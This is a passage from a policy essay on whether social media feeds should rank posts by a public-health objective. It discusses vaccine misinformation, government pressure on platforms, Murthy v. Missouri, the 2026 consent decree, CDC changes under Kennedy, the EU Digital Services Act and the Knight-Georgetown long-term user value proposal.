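The harm to others also depends on the vaccine. Two doses of measles vaccine prevent about 97% of cases, so a parent who refuses them puts other people's babies at risk. COVID-19 vaccines were much better at preventing severe illness than at stopping the virus from spreading, especially after new variants arrived. In early 2021 it was reasonable to expect them to protect other people more than they did. Unvaccinated patients still took up hospital beds that others needed, but the argument from harm to others is weaker for COVID-19 than for measles. A platform would have to make that argument separately for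 each vaccine.

### When officials were wrong

Facebook could foresee a good deal in 2021 because its staff had warned managers about the comments. Knowing which claims will turn out to be wrong is harder for a platform, and official advice was an imperfect guide.

Soave (2021) made this objection in *Congress Grilling Tech Companies on COVID-19 Misinformation Is a Bit Rich*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason during the campaign. He argued that the federal government had "repeatedly misinformed the American public". A year earlier Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known pandemic adviser, had told people not to bother buying masks unless they were in a health care setting. The CDC had changed its advice on whether to stay three feet apart or six. Soave also thought officials were themselves undermining vaccination by quarrelling in public with the manufacturer AstraZeneca and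 telling vaccinated people to keep wearing masks. He accepted that some mistakes were understandable with a new disease.

One of his own corrections soon became outdated. He complained that officials had misled people about how unlikely they were to pass on the virus after vaccination, but new variants then made transmission by vaccinated people common. President Biden made a similar mistake in July 2021, when he told a television audience that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19. A feed that ranked posts higher for agreeing with the White House would have promoted that claim.

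A simple calculation shows how accurate the official view has to be. Let p be the share of demoted posts that are wrong, h the harm avoided by demoting a wrong post, and c the harm done by demoting a correct one. Demotion does more good than harm if:

p × h > (1 − p) × c

If 95% of the demoted posts are wrong, demotion is worthwhile unless hiding a correct post does more than 19 times as much harm as hiding a wrong one prevents. If only 60% are wrong, the limit falls to 1.5 times. Hiding a correct post can do a lot of harm, because such posts are one way official mistakes come to light.

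### True news that discourages people

A platform has a reason to demote accurate but discouraging news, since unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered vaccination intentions an estimated 46 times as much as flagged ones. But this is harder to justify, because many of the demoted posts would be true.

In April 2021 American health agencies paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women, out of nearly seven million recipients, developed a rare and serious kind of blood clot. The news probably put some people off vaccination altogether, but it also gave younger women a good reason to choose a different vaccine. Demoting such headlines in feeds would have kept that information from some of the people who most needed it.

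In July 2021 a Facebook employee wrote to a senior executive, "The Surgeon General wants us to remove true information about side effects." The email appears in *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by staff of the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee.

A reasonable counterargument is that a feed can mislead people with true stories if it shows one unexplained death to tens of millions of people and hardly mentions the millions of uneventful vaccinations. That is a much stronger reason to add the missing numbers, or to stop showing the same person the same story repeatedly, than to hide the story.

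### Who does the weighing

Most people would agree that someone who foresees harm should take it into account, but it is less clear that a company should do this for everyone who uses its feed. At the October 2025 hearing, Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who chaired it, told Google that he did not think "a tech monopoly should be deciding what the American citizens get to hear". He was talking about a video on election fraud that YouTube had removed, but the objection applies equally to vaccines. Cruz also said that the government should not be the arbiter of truth.

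In 2021, Facebook's own decisions were hard to separate from government pressure. The committee's report reproduces subpoenaed company emails about pressure from the Biden administration. In April, Nick Clegg told colleagues that Andy Slavitt, an adviser to the president, was "outraged" that Facebook had left up a post comparing vaccines to asbestos poisoning. Clegg had replied to Slavitt that removing it would be a significant incursion into free expression. By July, he was suggesting that Facebook find ways to be responsive, given the "bigger fish we have to fry" with the administration. According to an August email, Facebook was looking for more aggressive policies because of the administration's continued criticism.

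The pressure was about ranking as well as removal. When the White House complained to Amazon about anti-vaccine books, Amazon staff prepared to ask whether officials wanted the books removed or were more concerned about the order of search results. On the day of their meeting, Amazon began marking such books "Do Not Promote".

In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the committee that officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" to censor some COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House ‘Pressured’ Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024) reports that he called the pressure wrong but wrote that the decision to remove content was Meta's.

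### What the Supreme Court decided

Both halves of Zuckerberg's statement matter legally because the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials for pressuring platforms to suppress their posts. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against them in *Murthy v. Missouri*, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law.

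*Supreme Court Sends Message with Narrow Standing Holding in Murthy v. Missouri*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains the Court's reasoning. The plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, so to have standing (the right to sue) they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their speech because of something an official did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found that they had not, partly because the platforms had moderated such content before officials became involved. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that at least one plaintiff had shown such a risk.

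Facebook's vaccine work shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company acted on its own judgement or under government pressure. In March 2021, Facebook's data scientists were asking for stronger measures while the White House was also complaining. Either could have been the reason Facebook began demoting discouraging posts in May. The August email is better evidence that pressure led to a particular change, though it does not prove that officials had threatened the company.

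The companies still describe the period differently. At the 2025 hearing, Neil Potts of Meta said the pressure was wrong and that Meta wished it "had been more outspoken about it". Markham Erickson of Google said his company had sometimes told the government no. Both said their companies had made the final choices.

Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, proposed a test at the hearing for distinguishing persuasion from coercion. The contact must come from the government, the official must have real power to punish or reward, and there must be enough evidence that the official genuinely intends to use it. By this test, a health agency that sends data on side effects to a platform is not coercing anyone. Creeley added that users cannot tell whether officials influenced the removal of their posts, so he wants a law requiring the government to disclose its contacts with platforms.

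In March 2026 the Trump administration settled the states' lawsuit. The settlement bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish platforms that do not suppress protected speech, "including through altering their algorithms". It thus recognises that a government can suppress speech through ranking. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, agencies may still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong. Particle.news' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reports that the settlement lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts and the two states' official ones.

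None of this rules out a platform's right to choose a health objective for itself, but it shows why people might doubt that the choice was free. A platform could ease those doubts by publishing its reasons and its contacts with officials.

### When the authority changes

On the third day of Biden's presidency, the White House asked Twitter to remove a tweet by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines. Four years later Kennedy became health secretary, with authority over the CDC.

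In June 2025 US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and appointed new ones. In November the CDC changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. Early in 2026 it cut the number of immunisations it recommends for children from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*.

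The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued. In March a federal court blocked the changes (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026), and the administration appealed. In May President Trump ordered the CDC to follow an assessment that called for fewer childhood vaccines. Another order, signed after a legal setback, advised parents and doctors to space vaccines out. By late September the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stopped (Stobbe, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, 2026).

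Suppose a platform had been adding a point to every post that agreed with the CDC. In 2024, a paediatrician's post saying that vaccines do not cause autism would have received the point. By the end of 2025 the CDC's position had changed, so her post would have lost the point and one suggesting that vaccines might cause autism could have gained it, although the evidence had hardly changed and nobody at the platform would have changed the code. In the summer of 2026, a court, a president and an agency disagreed about the vaccine schedule, and the platform could not have determined which version was official.

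Kennedy's supporters would see the new advice as a correction and say the old ranking was the biased one. Anyone who defends ranking by official authority has to accept its results under governments they distrust, which is a serious problem for the simplest kind of health objective.

### Several authorities, or the evidence itself

A platform could instead follow the majority view of several health bodies in different countries. Suppose it consults five, each of which is wrong on 10% of disputed questions. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But health bodies read the same studies and pay attention to each other. If all five share a mistake on 5% of questions, the majority will be wrong at least that often, and adding more bodies that share those mistakes won't help. Early in 2020, for example, both the CDC and the World Health Organization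 advised healthy members of the public against wearing masks.

Using several bodies therefore protects well against political change in one country but does little against an error that most experts share. It also assumes that there is one right answer, when two agencies can give different advice and both be right for their own populations. The CDC took its shorter schedule from Denmark, but Techdirt cites a Danish official who pointed out that Denmark has free universal health care and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it does not vaccinate against.

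Someone also has to choose which health bodies a platform follows. A platform that followed the American Academy of Pediatrics instead of the CDC in 2026 would have sided with one party to a lawsuit.

Ranking posts by the quality of evidence makes a feed less dependent on who runs the health agencies. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, and that remains true whoever runs the CDC. A platform could publish the standards it uses, explain each rating and let people appeal. This approach works best for factual claims that researchers have studied for years, and badly for new ones, such as a claim about an unexplained death last week, because there is no good evidence yet on either side.

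Evidence alone cannot settle what people should do either. Studies can estimate how many infections a vaccine prevents and how many side effects it causes, but a recommendation also depends on how many side effects are worth accepting to prevent an infection. The most defensible health objective is probably narrow. The feed would demote claims that strong evidence contradicts, add context to claims that are still uncertain, and leave disagreements about policy alone.

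### Platforms step back

Platforms have mostly moved away from even this much. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy in November 2022. In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending its American fact-checking programme. Potts told the Senate that Meta had also lifted restrictions on topics of frequent political debate, and described the changes as a return to the company's ideals about free expression.

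In September 2025 YouTube's parent company told the House Judiciary Committee that it would let creators apply to return if YouTube had banned them for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 or election rules that no longer applied. At the hearing Erickson defended the old election rules as suited to a time when real-world harm was possible. YouTube dropped those rules once the danger had passed. The same reasoning could justify temporary health rules in an emergency, but it would not excuse mistakes made while they were in force.

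These changes may reflect principle, but they also suited a new administration. Lima-Strong notes that Meta has courted Republicans more aggressively than Google has since Trump took office. A company that increases moderation to satisfy one government may reduce it to satisfy the next, so its policy on health could change at every election.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including any "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on public health. The assessment must cover their recommender systems. Platforms must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks, with particular attention to fundamental rights such as free expression.

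This comes close to writing the argument for a health objective into law, but the Act does not prescribe a ranking. The platform decides how to respond, independent auditors check its work, and the European Commission can impose fines. This division of roles makes it harder for officials to dictate how a platform treats a particular post, though a company that fears a fine may still remove too much.

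Large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use a personal profile of the user. This is usually a chronological or otherwise non-personalised feed, and few people use it. It gives users a choice but may do little for public health, since Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than its ranked one. In its guide to the Act, the Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that platforms rank this feed by what users in general value, which requires no individual profiles.

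Enforcement has been slow and has mostly concerned other matters. In early 2025 all of the Commission's inquiries into recommender systems were unresolved. That October a Dutch court ordered Meta to make users' choice of a non-profiled feed permanent, because its apps kept switching users back to the profiled one. In December the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its personalised recommendations, broke the Act.

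The TikTok case is the closest of these to health, but it concerns harm to the app's users. So does the largest recent American case. In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general over alleged deception and harm to minors, agreeing to change Facebook and Instagram and potentially pay about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Regulators have an easier case to make when a product harms its own users, especially children, than when it persuades adults of something that may harm others.

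### Long-term user value

In a report by Moehring and colleagues, the Knight-Georgetown working group proposes that platforms optimise for long-term user value, a standard that does not require anyone to decide what is true about vaccines. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines this value by users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". A platform could learn these from settings, surveys or small groups of users who deliberate at length. Widespread regret among users would be a sign that the platform had failed.

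Every user would be able to choose a feed designed for long-term value. Minors would get one by default, as would everyone else where the law allows. Platforms would also have to publish the weights in their rankings and the measures they use to judge their product teams.

Published weights can mislead because they depend on the units in which each signal is measured. By measuring time spent in seconds instead of minutes, a platform could cut its reported weight to a sixtieth without changing the ranking. Moehring and colleagues therefore propose that platforms multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal before reporting it. The result shows how much each signal typically moves a post's score.

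The proposal lets users set the goal, so it avoids most of the objections to a health objective but does little to prevent harm to others. A parent who has thought carefully and still wants every report of a vaccine injury would continue to get those reports.

The proposal addresses harm to others only by measuring it. The required year-long holdouts would track some harms to individuals and society, but each platform would define those harms. For countries outside the United States, the group adds a duty to measure and publish the total harm that recommender systems do to at-risk populations, which it left out of its American guidance because of the First Amendment. Publishing these figures would put public pressure on a platform to improve them, but the proposal would not require the platform to accept any loss of user value to do so.

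Under the plan for minors, platforms may use guidance from health authorities to work out what is good for children, but they would have to decide which authorities to trust. The deliberating groups could go further if a platform asked them what obligations it has to people who do not use it. The proposal does not suggest asking this, and would draw the groups from the platform's own users.
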